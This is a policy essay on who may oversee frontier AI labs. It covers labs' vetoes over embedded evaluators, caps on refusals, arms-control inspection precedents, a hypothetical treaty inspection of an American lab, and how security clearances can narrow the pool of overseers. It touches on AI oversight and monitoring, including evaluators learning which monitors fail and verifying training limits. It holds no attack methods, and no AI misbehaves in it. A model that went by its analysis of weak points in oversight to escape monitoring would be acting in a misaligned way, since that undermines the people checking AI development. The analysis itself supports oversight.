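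A national bank has no right to a different federal examiner. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, appoints the examiners, and the law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank that thinks an examiner is wrong can appeal the findings or go to the agency's ombudsman. Congress required both channels in 1994.

The regulators have to manage conflicts of interest themselves, so they limit inspectors' shareholdings and loans and move inspectors before they become too friendly with the staff they inspect. This arrangement works only because the regulator can punish a company that refuses an inspector. A nuclear operator that locked one out could lose its licence. Labs don't need a licence to train models, so for now a lab could be bound by this arrangement only if it signed a contract giving up its right to object, and it could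 decline to renew that contract.

A ban on formal refusals doesn't protect an inspector from her own employer, either. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs, after about seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that it fired her because of her findings, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

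### Thirty evaluators, five specialists

Suppose 30 people are qualified to work as embedded evaluators at a lab, and five of them can tell from a training run's records where a model learned a dangerous behavior. The lab rejects ten of the 30.

If a lab may refuse ten of thirty qualified people, it can remove every specialist from a small group. In this example, only five of the thirty can read a training run. If the lab refuses people for reasons unrelated to that skill, an average of 3.3 of the five remain. There is a 97% chance that at least two remain, which is enough for one to check the other's work. If the lab picks its refusals to protect its training records, it refuses all five specialists and any five others. The lab can then truthfully say that it accepted two-thirds of the names, but none of the twenty people left can read a training run.

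| Arrangement | Whom the lab can keep out | Specialists left if the lab targets them |
|---|---|---|
| Lab approves each person | Anyone | 0 |
| Lab may object to names on a list | Anyone, until a reviewing body steps in | 0 at first |
| Lab proposes three people, and a government picks one | 27 of the 30, before the government sees a name | 0 |
| Lab has no veto | Nobody | 5 |

In this example, the shortlist lets the lab exclude 27 people without refusing any of them, though it looks fairer than approval by the lab because an official makes the final choice.

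A lab doesn't have to remove all five specialists, either. If it refuses only the one who published a damaging report last year, the other four can see that the report led to her rejection. Each of them will have to consider that when deciding how firmly to word their next report.

The example probably makes the case of the lab's opponents look stronger than it is in one respect. Skills aren't all-or-nothing, and a good engineer could learn to read training records in a few months. That would help in a standing programme like METR's at Anthropic, but not much in a six-week pilot.

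### Honest reasons to refuse

Labs have good reasons to reject particular people. An evaluator might be suing the company, married to one of its executives, or negotiating for a job at its main rival. The evaluator's employer should catch these conflicts of interest, but evaluation organisations are small and may miss them or lack the staff to act on them.

Inspectors have also been involved in spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons, and Iraq had no right to choose its inspectors. Iraqi officials often accused the commission of working for American intelligence, but they had plenty to hide, and many people dismissed the complaint. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's monitoring work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. A lab that fears spying by a rival government,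 or its own, could cite this case when asking for the right to reject an overseer.

Past leaks are the hardest reason for rejection to judge. If METR hired one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October and proposed him for its team at OpenAI, the company would say it had already found him in breach of trust over confidential information. He would say that OpenAI had punished him for doing his job and was now punishing him again. He would also be exceptionally well qualified for the work, because he would know where OpenAI keeps its records and which of its monitors fail. Outsiders couldn't tell an honest refusal from a vindictive one without the evidence that OpenAI has declined to publish.

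The practical argument for a veto is that labs are more likely to admit overseers if they can refuse some of them. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because they could refuse individual inspectors, and many might not have agreed without that right. Embedded evaluation is voluntary, so a lab that couldn't refuse any evaluator might decline to host them at all. This is a good argument for letting a lab refuse a few people, but not for an unlimited right, because a lab that wants public credit for hosting evaluators has a reason to accept some limits.

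### Testing the safeguards

A cap on refusals protects rare skills only if the cap is smaller than the number of people who have them. For the five specialists, that means a cap of four or fewer.

| Refusals allowed, of 30 | Specialists left on average if refusals are unrelated to skill | Specialists left if the lab targets them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4 |

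A cap of one-sixth of the list lets the lab remove every specialist. Even a cap of three could fail if the two remaining specialists are busy at another lab. The cap should cover all refusals in force at any time, because a lab that got three new refusals each January while the old ones still stood could remove the remaining specialists in the second year.

A lab might have more good objections than a low cap allows. American courts solved a similar problem in choosing juries. In a federal civil trial, each side can normally reject three potential jurors without explanation, and can ask the judge to remove any number of others for a specific reason such as bias. A lab could likewise reject one or two proposed overseers without explanation, and an independent person would decide on its other objections.

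**Written reasons** do little unless someone tests them, because a lab's lawyers could cite "security concerns" as easily as American prosecutors can give race-neutral reasons for rejecting jurors. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), prosecutors have not been allowed to reject jurors because of their race, and must offer another explanation if the defence challenges them. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had removed one black man for his long, unkempt hair and another for his facial hair. The Supreme Court held that an explanation at that stage had to be race-neutral but not persuasive or even plausible, and left the trial judge to decide whether it was honest.

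In 2019 Iran barred an IAEA inspector, claiming that she had set off an explosives detector at the entrance to its Natanz plant. The agency said it disagreed with Iran's account, but no neutral body ruled on the matter, so giving a reason did not settle the dispute. It is still worth requiring a lab to give written reasons for rejecting an overseer, because they record its explanation at the time. If the lab later hires someone with the same alleged problem, its critics can compare the two cases.

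**Treating silence as consent after a deadline** stops a lab from blocking someone by never answering. The treaty periods are too long for AI work. Three months is twice the length of Transluce's pilot, and even 30 days would have been useless in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's terms for professional-services subcontractors already require a list of names 15 days before work starts, so a lab should be able to answer within 15 days. For emergencies, the lab would have to approve a list of people in advance. A deadline wouldn't have helped the IAEA in 2023, since Iran refused openly.

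**An independent judge** would help most in telling an honest refusal from a vindictive one. International arbitration has used a similar procedure for decades. Under the rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, a party can challenge an arbitrator if there are justifiable doubts about her impartiality or independence. The party must do so within 15 days of learning of the problem. If the other side disagrees and the arbitrator won't step down, a neutral appointing authority can decide. An AI lab and its evaluator could choose a retired judge together before any dispute arises, and have her sign a suitable confidentiality agreement. She could read the evidence against METR's hypothetical recruit in private and announce only the result.

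The IAEA's experience shows why the judge's decision must also be binding. The Board of Governors took almost nine months to call on Iran to reverse its decision, and Iran ignored it. A contract could let a disputed evaluator start work with limited access while the judge decides, and require the lab to admit her fully if it loses. The judge would need about a week. The judge still couldn't settle some cases, such as those based on a warning from an intelligence agency that the lab is forbidden to share.

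Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot refuse an inspector once an inspection is announced. The same rule would prevent a lab from adjusting the team to the subject of an investigation, but only if the lab approves the list of overseers before it knows the subject. Pilots so far have tended to settle the scope and the team together, so a lab that agrees to an investigation of its training records can see at once which researchers to worry about. It would be better for the lab to approve, say, 15 people in January and for the evaluator to choose six of them in March, when the subject is known.

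The convention's version has no exception for new evidence. If the lab learns in April that one of the six is taking money from a foreign intelligence service, it has to be able to act that day. It could suspend her access and let the evaluator pick a replacement from the same list. The evaluator would still choose the team, so the lab would gain nothing by inventing the evidence unless everyone on the list with her skills was already busy.

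**Publication of refusals** lets outsiders look for patterns. The evaluator could publish the number of people the lab refused and the skills they had, but not their names, since a researcher whom a lab has publicly called a security risk may struggle to find work. In the example, the refusal of ten of 30 people would look unremarkable until outsiders learned that the ten included all five specialists in training runs, which would happen only about once in 565 tries if refusals were random.

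Iran's refusals became public within hours, but the publicity didn't change its decisions. Publicity may work better on companies that are asking customers, investors and legislators to trust them. Transluce has promised to report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined. Its published terms contain no similar promise about staff OpenAI rejects, and adding one would do OpenAI very little harm if it doesn't want to reject anyone.

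Publication has to cover access as well as people, because a lab that had to admit every specialist could still withhold the useful files, and so would have little reason to object to anyone by name. Apollo got its team of six into OpenAI, but according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, also recalled outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope during the week he left, in a statement that thezvi reproduced.

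## Staffing an international inspectorate

Apollo and OpenAI are arguing about access under one country's laws. A treaty body that inspected AI labs in both the United States and China, which does not exist, would have to work under two countries' laws. Neither government would accept the other's vetting, and the United States clears almost nobody but its own citizens, so inspectors could not hold a clearance that both sides recognised. Arms-control treaties have faced the same problem for decades and have mostly dealt with it by controlling what inspectors see and whom they may tell.

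### What replaces a clearance

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapon stores in countries that don't trust one another. Its inspectors are international civil servants who answer to the organisation, not their home governments. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires each job description to state what confidential information the holder may see. It also requires staff to sign a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the next five years, and separately forbids them, with no time limit, to disclose what they learned. They may not pass on what they learn about an inspected country to any state, including their own.

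The OPCW must also notify a country at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that country. The annex calls this access "clearance" but doesn't require a background investigation.

Inspectors also have legal protection, so that governments can't arrest them for what they find. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, they have much the same immunity as diplomats during an inspection, and the host can't seize their papers. This is a serious drawback for a lab, because an American evaluator who stole training code could go to prison, but a treaty inspector who did the same couldn't be prosecuted during her visit unless the organisation's Director-General waived her immunity. Afterwards her immunity would cover only official acts, which presumably don't include theft, but by then she might be in a country that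 wouldn't extradite her.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes up for this by letting the inspected state hide things. In a challenge inspection, which one member state demands because it suspects another of cheating, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

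An AI lab could use most of these measures. But a covered server looks the same whatever it is computing, so inspectors could verify much less from the doorway than they can at a chemical plant.

### Each side's own nationals

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other without neutral staff. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes, required inspectors to be citizens of the inspecting country. Each side could list up to 200 inspectors. An ordinary team could have at most ten members, and at least two had to speak the host country's language.

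Neither side had to trust the other's inspectors, because each relied on escorts and tight limits on what inspectors could do. An inspector could disclose what she saw only with her own government's permission, the reverse of the OPCW's rule, so her hosts had to assume that her government would learn everything. Inspectors could look at a missile and measure it from outside. If they wanted a photograph, an escort took it and each side kept a copy.

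The INF Treaty also let up to 30 inspectors live beside a missile factory in each country, according to International Information Programs. Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while their counterparts did the same at Magna in Utah. In May 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles, and the heads of the American and Soviet teams both signed the report (Harahan 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). Inspections continued after the Soviet Union broke up, with four of its successors dividing those at American sites among themselves, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012).

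New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, worked the same way. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation three years later. The treaty had no neutral inspectors, so the inspections ended when one party withdrew its cooperation.

This approach works better for inspecting chips than for inspecting AI models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements suggests that inspectors might visit data centres to count chips and check them for tampering, perhaps under an arrangement like START's. A Chinese official counting chips in Texas would learn little more than the inspection requires. If he read a lab's training code instead, he could learn methods that his own country's labs would use.

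### Mixed staffs

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors of many nationalities, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The treaty article reproduced by Acts Online allows the OPCW to employ only citizens of its member states and requires it to recruit as widely as it can. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

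Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. In Syria's case, neutral staff could establish the facts but couldn't make a great power act on them. The OPCW found Syria in violation in 2021 and suspended its privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the UN Security Council (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

For challenge inspections, the convention has a stricter nationality rule that bars nationals of both the inspected state and the requesting state from the team. This keeps inspectors from having to choose between loyalty to their country and accurate reporting. The requesting state can still name an observer to accompany the team. Nobody knows how well the rule works, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

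The rule would make an AI inspectorate hard to staff. If China accused an American lab, the rule would bar both American and Chinese inspectors. By MacroPolo's count, those two countries produced 75% of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022. The count leaves out researchers working elsewhere, but the inspectorate would still have to find most of its experts in the remaining quarter, and many of those already work for the labs.

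### When Iraq barred Americans

UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons, borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which continued to pay them. Working with inspectors from the IAEA, it found weapons programmes that went well beyond what outside intelligence agencies had suspected, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation.

On 29 October 1997, Iraq announced that no American could take part in UNSCOM's work inside the country. Richard Butler, the Australian who ran the commission, responded at a press briefing that it had 180 staff of 35 nationalities, with the largest shares from Chile (22%), the United States (14%) and Britain (11%) (United Nations, 1997). Two weeks earlier he had said that only ten of about 100 staff in Baghdad were American. Some of the other Americans did bookkeeping in New York.

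Those figures don't fully address Iraq's complaint, because a head count treats a bookkeeper the same as a chief inspector. UNSCOM also used about 1,000 people a year, mostly on short assignments, and Butler said he had no idea how many were American. He called sorting staff by nationality "distasteful" and argued that honest scientists from any country would draw the same conclusions from the same data. He was probably right about the conclusions, but nationality also affects where an inspector sends what she learns, and later reports of American eavesdropping through the commission showed that Iraq's suspicion had some basis.

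Iraq expelled the Americans on 13 November and said that the commission's other staff could carry on. Butler refused what he called an "illegal separation of nationalities" and withdrew everyone except a skeleton staff, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Baghdad Expels Americans; U.N. Team Pulls Out*. He had already acknowledged the risk of stopping the work. Inspections had halted before the expulsion, and two days before it he had told a United Nations briefing that his staff couldn't verify whether Iraq was using equipment that could make a significant amount of biological weapons within a week.

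UNSCOM's full staff, including the Americans, returned to Iraq on 21 November 1997 after Russia brokered a deal. Its leaders discussed making the teams more diverse that day, according to IPS's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997). The United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology records that Iraq blocked another team in January 1998 for having too many Americans and Britons. UNSCOM left Iraq for good at the end of 1998.

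UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, changed who employed the inspectors. Under its organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), most staff became UN employees under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. Specialists who joined for single inspections trained in advance and got UN contracts when UNMOVIC called on them. UNMOVIC could accept experts paid by governments only in special circumstances. The British government told Parliament in 2002 that UNMOVIC had no duty even to say which Britons it hired (Hansard, 2002).

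The new rules did not by themselves persuade Iraq, which kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and let it in only under the threat of war. The inspectorate also lost experience in the change, since about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. Once admitted, though, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in under four months. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no evidence that Iraq had revived its chemical or biological programmes. The United States and its allies still invaded, and American search teams later came to much the same conclusion.

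Military pressure explains much of Iraq's cooperation, so comparing UNSCOM with UNMOVIC is not a clean test of whether inspectors should be lent or employed directly. The case for direct employment is that it removes an obvious tie of loyalty to the lender. An AI inspectorate could hardly afford to hire specialists, so governments and labs would be tempted to lend them. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at the leading labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A roster like UNMOVIC's would suit AI better than lending, because specialists could keep their normal jobs and take short contracts, provided that none of them worked at a rival lab.

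### Nationals who already know the secret

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help any other country build a bomb. When the IAEA comes across warhead designs, as it did in Libya in 2004, it therefore assigns them to staff who are nationals of those five states. Similarly, in December 2002 the Security Council's five permanent members, which are the same five countries, received Iraq's full weapons declaration, while the ten elected members received an edited copy.

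Using weapons experts from nuclear-armed states as inspectors works because their governments already have better designs. France, for example, would gain almost nothing if a French inspector told it about a crude Libyan warhead design.

AI has no equivalent group of states. The United States and China both have companies that can train very capable models, but those companies keep their important secrets from one another and largely from their own governments. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what an inspector already knows. A Canadian who has worked at OpenAI would learn less from inspecting it than an American official who hadn't. The nuclear practice also depends on the inspectors' countries being ahead of the inspected one. Chinese inspectors in a leading American lab could see methods better than China's.

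The practice could still work in two situations. Americans and Chinese could jointly inspect a lab in a third country that was well behind the labs in their own countries. And if a test involved nuclear weapon design, the five nuclear-weapon states could supply the people who grade the model's answers.

Engineers have also tried to remove the need for inspectors from trusted countries. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would let inspectors from any country check plutonium from dismantled warheads. The machine measured the material inside a closed container and showed the results only as coloured lights, one for each question, such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade. They built prototypes but never used them in a real inspection, partly because any such device has to satisfy both sides. The host must be sure that it leaks no secrets,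 and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it.

### Proposals for AI

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), who took part in a two-day research event in April 2026, used a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to study who carries out inspections. *Who Watches?* sorts 99 verification mechanisms from arms-control agreements by inspector and number of parties. In agreements between two states, the states inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more states, they did so in only about half, and organisations did the rest. Organisations ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, compared with the three or so expected from their 21% share of all mechanisms.

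The counts accurately describe what states have agreed to, but they are a weaker guide to what states should do. Two countries with no joint organisation can send only their own people, so the first result is close to inevitable. The data also cover what treaties allowed, not whether the inspections caught anyone. The OPCW's unused right to a challenge inspection would count the same as one that inspectors used every month.

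Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing labs under bilateral agreements and build an international body over time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, since hundreds of states can't easily inspect one another. Its first layer would be remote monitoring of signs such as power use and chip exports. Unusual readings would trigger a visit automatically, so no state would have to accuse a powerful rival. They also warn that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives experienced people out.

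In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme, looked for an AI version of each, and rated its technical, institutional, political and timing difficulties. The ratings are one researcher's judgement.

Krawec describes three ways of gathering information on AI developers in detail. A database of public information, like the one the IAEA updates twice a day from news, journals and social media, looks highly feasible. Voluntary reporting by labs ranks second. A compulsory inventory of a data centre's hardware is the least feasible for now, because no body has the power to demand one. Krawec doesn't discuss inspectors' nationalities, but people who compile public information need no access to a lab, so an inspectorate could hire them from any country and apply its strictest rules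 only to the few who go inside.

Wasil is more doubtful about the institution itself, arguing that treaty bodies verify well but that enforcement depends on the great powers, whose positions change with their leaders. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks such a body would need "a highly international staff" to be credible, as well as access to the largest data centres. He adds that a mixed staff can't solve every problem, since inspectors could track the ten largest data centres much more easily than they could notice that a company had switched off one safety feature. A dangerous change might also take only hours.

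*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises the objection that judging what an AI model can do may take people as capable as those who made it, whereas a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one. This objection is strong against a treaty that limits capabilities but weak against one that limits chips or computing power, so what the treaty limits largely determines whom the inspectorate must hire.

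### Ten inspectors at an American lab

Suppose the United States, China and 40 other countries sign a treaty that bans any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the model has passed agreed safety tests. Suppose also that an American lab is due for a routine inspection, 100 days after the last one. Assume that it has declared one data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

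The team has ten members, the INF limit, and they divide the work by how secret it is.

| Task | Nationalities | What they see | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the team | Swiss | The others' answers, no lab material | The final report |
| Count chips | Two Chinese, one Norwegian, one South African | Chips, serial numbers and power meters, with screens off and network equipment covered | A count that the lab's staff also sign |
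| Check training records | One Singaporean, one Brazilian | Raw logs, on a lab machine in a closed room | Yes or no: did any run pass the limit? |
| Test the model | One French, one Indian | The model's answers to the agreed tests | Pass or fail for each test |
| Check what leaves the building | Uruguayan | The written answers and the draft report | Nothing; removes anything the treaty doesn't require |

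Chinese nationals count the chips because this task most needs Beijing's trust and exposes the fewest of the lab's secrets. Running without a break for 100 days, the declared chips could have done 8.64 × 10²⁶ operations, about 14% below the limit. The lab would have needed roughly 115,700 chips to exceed the limit in that time, so the counters have to rule out about 15,700 hidden chips. They can do this without seeing any of the lab's code.

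Counting the chips isn't enough if a run began before the last visit, if the lab used another data centre, or if the chips are faster than declared, so two people also read the logs. They use a program that American and Chinese experts have already examined, and they compare the logs with the power readings to check that the lab hasn't falsified them. The logs stay at the lab under seal, as the OPCW's rules allow for sensitive documents, so a second pair can check them if the first two disagree.

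Only four of the ten see the lab's raw material, and nobody sees the weights or the source code. The governments in Washington and Beijing get the chip count and the answers. If each person with access to the raw material had a 1% chance of leaking it (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 3.9% with four people and 9.6% with all ten.

Each pair includes one person from a country with close ties to the United States and one from a member of BRICS, which includes China and Russia, so anyone wanting to falsify an answer would need a partner from the other side. The drawback is that two people know each secret instead of one.

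Some situations would change the list. If a test involved nuclear weapon design, a British or Russian colleague would have to replace the Indian tester, because India has nuclear weapons but isn't one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. If China had formally accused the lab, the OPCW's rule would require people from third countries to replace the two Chinese counters, and China could ask to send an observer.

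American and Chinese experts would still do much of the hardest thinking before the visit, when they write the tests and check the program. This partly answers the objection in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, since running a good test takes less skill than designing one. This preparation doesn't help when a model behaves oddly and an inspector has to work out why on the spot.

### Objections from Washington, Beijing and the lab

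The US government would worry first about the four people with raw access. Any of them could sell what she saw, her immunity would shield her during the visit, and a five-year secrecy agreement might not deter her. The plan's best answer is that four people with no copies and no code can take much less than a lab's own staff can. The government would probably also insist on powers like those it has over chemical inspections. The U.S. Code lets the President reject an OPCW inspector as a risk to national security or "economic well-being", without court review, and federal employees accompany the inspectors. Congress would also have to exempt inspectors from the deemed-export rules, or the Singaporean inspector might need a licence to read the logs.

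US officials would object to Chinese nationals inside an American data centre. The INF treaty is a useful precedent, since Soviet officers were stationed outside a factory in Utah for years. But those officers stayed at the gate and already knew the factory's product well, whereas inspectors inside a modern data centre might learn something from its layout. Washington could insist on inspectors from third countries, but it would then have to accept them in China instead of Americans.

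Beijing would point out that Norway and France are American allies, and that many AI experts from neutral countries have studied or worked in the United States. It would remember UNSCOM. It might also say that a "no" from the program proves little because the American lab controls the room, the machine and the covers over the equipment. Pairing the inspectors and examining the program in advance would reduce the doubt but not remove it. The main test is whether the method would catch a determined government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates verification methods partly by the probability of quickly detecting a violation by "a highly motivated major government", and also by false alarms and how well they protect the inspected side's secrets. Nobody has tested this plan in that way.

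China would also have to accept the same kind of visit to one of its labs, with two Americans counting the chips. A government would sign more readily if it gained more from inspecting than it lost by being inspected, so the terms would probably be harder to agree on if one country moved far ahead.

An AI lab could object that its government would sign the treaty but the lab would bear the loss from a leak. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its own staff. Under the same rule, a company that lost a year's lead because of a leaked training log would have nobody to sue. Congress could set up a compensation fund, but the company would have to prove what the secret was worth, probably by revealing more about it.

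## Testing whether clearance leaves a state-aligned pool

If a country requires its overseers of AI labs to hold security clearances, its government alone decides who qualifies. Critics argue that this produces a state-aligned pool, meaning that the possible overseers are limited to people whom that government approves, funds or can exclude. By contrast, a treaty inspectorate could pair people from rival countries so that no single government chose the inspectors.

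They argue that requiring clearances lets the state decide who may oversee the labs. Labs that work closely with that state would then lose their independent critics, because officials have little reason to admit someone who might embarrass a partner.

The first step is nearly true by definition, but it covers only work that requires a clearance. Overseers currently need one to see government secrets, but not to see the training code and logs that most of them want. A law requiring every embedded evaluator to hold a clearance would change this. The second step is a prediction about how officials behave, and we have a fair amount of evidence on that.

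### How the pool narrows

| Route | Who narrows the pool | What an excluded person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Congress and the President, through rules on citizenship and risk | Contest her own refusal, but not the citizenship rule |
| Choice of sponsor | The agency with the classified task | Practically nothing, since nobody has refused her |
| Revocation | Security officials, or the President directly | Appeal inside the government; sue over the method |
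| Review before publication | The agency that owns the secret | Sue, slowly, over particular deletions |
| Self-selection | The overseer herself | Nothing |

The sponsor's choice of whom to clear is the hardest of these to detect. An agency that wants outsiders to check its classified cyber tests will ask only one or two organisations. The rest get no Statement of Reasons and have nothing to appeal. If the chosen organisation writes an awkward report, the agency can let the contract lapse, and outsiders could not easily tell that from an ordinary budget decision.

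People who gain access to compartmented intelligence agree in writing to prepublication review, which mostly restricts criticism of the government. An evaluator who had signed such an agreement could usually still publish her opinion of a lab's commercial model, but she would need official permission to say that the National Security Agency had measured a model's hacking skills badly.

The courts enforce these agreements strictly. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still made him hand over his earnings from it. Officials can also use the review for political ends. In 2020 a career official, Ellen Knight, finished reviewing John Bolton's memoir of the Trump White House and concluded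 that nothing classified remained in it. A political appointee then started a second review, and Knight later alleged that White House lawyers had pressed her to help block the book.

Self-selection leaves almost no evidence, because nobody records the people who decide not to apply. *Purged by Tweet* (Hannah, 2026) gives one account of how it might start. Hannah had worked in intelligence for 41 years when the Director of National Intelligence revoked his clearance and 36 others in August 2025 and announced it on X. He learned of it from a friend. He says he had posted no political commentary and was given no specific allegation. He also says the aim was to frighten people still in service into silence, though he is guessing at the motive. Whatever the motive, if people can't tell why a colleague lost her clearance, the cautious ones will avoid anything that might have been the reason.

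### What the courts will review

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of past drinking problems and criminal convictions, two of which he had not disclosed. It then dismissed him because every job at the base required a clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not re-examine the Navy's judgement. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and one can be refused for reasons unrelated to a person's conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

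Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, objects that executive officials often cite *Egan* for nearly unchecked presidential power, though the case was originally about what Congress intended in a civil service statute. If Fisher is right, Congress could pass a law that lets judges review clearance decisions.

For decades after *Egan*, disputes mostly concerned security officials' decisions about individual employees. In 2018 President Trump announced that he had revoked the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director who had criticised him. A *Yale Law Journal* article by Goldberg cites this as an example of retaliation that commentators thought was within the President's power.

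Trump's second administration has done this on a much larger scale. On his first day back in office, he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. A March 2025 memorandum named Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and others, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Losing a clearance is mostly symbolic for a former president.

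The closest precedent for an evaluation nonprofit came that April, when Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the federal cybersecurity agency and vouched for the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the security company where he worked. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne within days. Officials can therefore harm an organisation for employing a critic without finding fault with its staff.

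An evaluator with a facility clearance would be even more exposed, because its senior manager must hold a personal clearance. According to Mondaq's *Security-Clearance Decisions And Employment Claims In The Space And Defense Sectors*, a company may become ineligible for cleared work if one of its officers loses a clearance. Revoking the senior manager's clearance could therefore suspend all of the evaluator's classified projects.

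### Mark Zaid's case

The best test of these powers so far is a lawsuit by Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer for government whistleblowers, including the intelligence officer whose 2019 complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades and needed classified material to advise his clients. In February 2025 he sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol, and the March memorandum put him on the list.

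Agencies revoked Zaid's clearance without assessing him individually, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). They even denied him access to documents he had filed for current clients. The government argued that courts had no power to consider the matter.

Judge Amir Ali disagreed on 23 December 2025. He accepted that courts cannot second-guess a security judgement about a particular person, but held that they can review how officials reach it. In this case, officials had made no individual judgement about Zaid. Ali found that the revocation had probably violated Zaid's freedom of speech and right to due process, and barred the government from enforcing the memorandum against him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* reports that the judge also found interference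 with the clients' right to choose their lawyer.

The ruling is an important but narrow limit on retaliation. It protects only Zaid, while the memorandum also targeted 14 other people, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). It came 276 days after the memorandum, more than twice the length of Apollo's four-month pilot. An evaluator who lost her clearance in the first week of such a pilot and won her case as quickly as Zaid did would still miss the rest of it.

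The bigger weakness is that an agency can do the same thing more carefully. Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reported that the government said it would restore Zaid's clearance during its appeal, but left open whether intelligence agencies might try to revoke it again for new reasons. If officials sent a critic a Statement of Reasons citing her foreign contacts, and adjudicators then decided against her, a judge would have trouble examining the motive for the decision. In a 2022 case described by Mondaq, a man accused the CIA of religious discrimination after it stopped processing him for a post following a psychological evaluation. A federal appeals court dismissed his claims because ruling on them would have meant reviewing a security judgement.

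In similar cases, four federal judges struck down Trump's orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. The orders sought to suspend the clearances of the firms' lawyers, restrict the lawyers' access to federal buildings and officials, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals in March 2026, then decided to continue them.

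Nine other large firms promised the administration close to $1 billion in free legal work in the spring of 2025 without waiting for the courts, although only one of them had received an order. They feared losing their clients' contracts as well as their clearances, since the orders threatened both. Judges later ruled the orders unlawful, but all nine firms had already given in, and evaluation nonprofits have far less money for lawyers.

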